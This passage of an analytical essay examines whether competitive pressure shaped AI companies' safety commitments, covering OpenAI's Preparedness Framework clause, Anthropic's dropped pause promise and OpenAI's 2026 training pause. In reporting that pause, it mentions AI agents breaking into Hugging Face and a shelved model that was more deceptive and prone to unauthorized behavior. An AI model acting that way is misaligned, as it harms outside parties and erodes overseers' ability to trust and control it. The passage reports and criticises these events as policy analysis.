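The reasoning does not depend on wanting to be first, either. Suppose that safeguards stop 95 of every 100 people who try to use an OpenAI model to help make a weapon. If an equally capable model without safeguards becomes available, those 95 can switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards would then have the same drawbacks as before but prevent far fewer attacks. The argument is weaker if the other model is less capable or harder to get, because the safeguards would still stop some of the 95.

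Tegmark was among the clause's critics, according to Fortune (2025). Under the clause, each developer could use another's carelessness as an excuse. If every developer followed OpenAI's third condition, they could not keep undercutting one another, because the least careful one would have no less careful developer to cite. But a developer that ignores the rule can lower the minimum for everyone. If it has no safeguards, almost anything OpenAI does will be "more protective". The public then depends on the first condition, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

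In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI introduced the change as one of several improvements and promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". It does not appear to have announced any use of the clause since. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Rivals can also affect a release without the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the internal committee that recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In its ordinary reviews, it has to consider "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make the committee more willing to approve a model, even if the formal requirements stay the same.

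Two other changes in the 2025 version show how little a search for race language would reveal. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. That reason is unrelated to rivals. OpenAI also adopted more automated tests, which suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". Competition could easily be why OpenAI wants to release models faster and so needs faster tests, but the company did not say so.

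### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of protections. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original text as requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

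Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. Instead, it has recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and a process for outside review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July version.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). An executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to *Business Insider*.

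Anthropic probably had its American rivals in mind at least as much as Chinese companies when it referred to "competitors", because it readily names China when it asks for export controls and did not do so here. Race framing may still have contributed indirectly. If the argument about China helped keep Congress from regulating AI, it helped create the lack of regulation that Anthropic complained about. That would be a long chain of influence, and the evidence that race framing blocked federal rules is weak.

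The claim that a lone pause achieves little can be checked with a simple calculation. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe:

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All four continue | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% |
| One pauses, and the other three behave as before | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| One pauses, and each of the others becomes riskier (7%) | 1 − 0.93³ = 19.6% |

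The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument requires. In the second row, one company's pause removes nearly a quarter of the danger, so it is not pointless. The pause backfires only if it makes the remaining companies considerably riskier, for instance because customers and researchers move to less careful developers. Anthropic may be right that this would happen, but "competitors are blazing ahead" does not establish it, because they might move just as fast whether or not Anthropic paused.

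The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The timing supports their complaint, since Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023 and a promise to pause for safety is most useful when others won't. In its defense, Anthropic may have expected governments to impose similar rules on everyone. GovAI notes that such company policies did become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. However, the California law relies on disclosure and does not specify when developers must stop.

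Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could do now. She also thinks it is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, competition exposed the company's priorities more than it changed them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. This is a race between companies, and it doesn't depend on anyone mentioning China.

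The same center organized a public statement on November 18, 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

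The signatures show broad support for the criticism, but most signers have no special knowledge of why Anthropic changed its policy. Tegmark also criticized OpenAI's clause, and his institute published the index that recorded the retreat from military bans, so these criticisms come partly from the same source.

### When companies chose to wait

OpenAI slowed model development in August 2026 after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It estimated that its new monitoring added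 about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work, and said the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays".

The post mentions the Preparedness Framework but not rivals. The framework already called for OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only part of its work, but the written threshold seems to have had some influence on the decision.

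OpenAI described the same pause differently in November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* considers AI from commercial, national and human perspectives and proposes safety standards that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, the company said that the pause had hurt it competitively and that a developer that held back alone could fall behind. Whether OpenAI mentioned competition depended partly on its purpose, which was to reassure people about its security in August and to get competitors to accept common limits in November.

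The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company giving up a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that benefit against unauthorized behavior. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was also more prone to deception than earlier ones. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that no private company should be making it.

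OpenAI had commercial reasons not to wait. In its coverage of the August pause, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that some OpenAI investors were disappointed (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ["Slamming on the brakes"]). The commercial sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

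Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive for waiting. Yicai quotes internet users who suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a disappointing training run, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. OpenAI announced the Astra decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump to discuss safety. None of this explains away the test results Jain described, but each factor would have made waiting easier.

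The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. The decision is useful evidence because American officials usually describe Moonshot as part of the threat.

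The precaution was modest but sensible for a model that anyone can download, because Moonshot cannot monitor how people use it afterwards. Moonshot may also have wanted to look responsible, since American security agencies had accused it six weeks earlier of copying American models. Even so, the precaution is a counterexample for any American executive who argues that Chinese developers take none. Nationality seems to be a poor guide to caution. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to an American company (xAI), a Chinese one (DeepSeek) and a European one (Mistral), and Mistral came last.

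### What people inside the companies have said

Almost none of the discussion that precedes a release is public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he described both companies as more focused on beating each other and global competitors to the most advanced model than on safety. His account is more informative than an outside critic's because he worked at both companies. But it is a general impression from someone who was leaving in protest, and it includes no example of either company skipping a test or rushing a release. He also groups commercial rivals with foreign ones, so we can't tell from his account which mattered more.

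Siddiqui relays a Bloomberg report about an OpenAI staff meeting that same month, at which Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. The condition that rivals take part suggests that he saw competitors as an obstacle to a longer pause. The rivals he had in mind were other leading AI laboratories, so this is not evidence of a race with China. Altman was also speaking to the whole company while staff were resigning over safety, and he must have known that his words could reach reporters.

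Published reasons are even weaker evidence of motive than remarks like these, because companies write them for regulators, customers, investors and employees, often after making the decision. Blaming competition for a loosened rule conveniently puts the responsibility on someone else, but few companies would want to announce that they had shortened a safety test to beat a rival. The known cases also probably make caution look more common than it is. A company that holds back a model can expect some praise for saying so, as OpenAI received from Jackson, but one that cuts a week of testing has no reason to tell anyone.

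Better evidence may already exist in company files. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A record of them doing so because a competitor was about to launch would be strong evidence that rivalry had changed a safety decision. It would not show that race framing had an effect, because the competitor's launch alone could have prompted the decision. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could look for similar cases there if their terms allow them to read the relevant messages and minutes.
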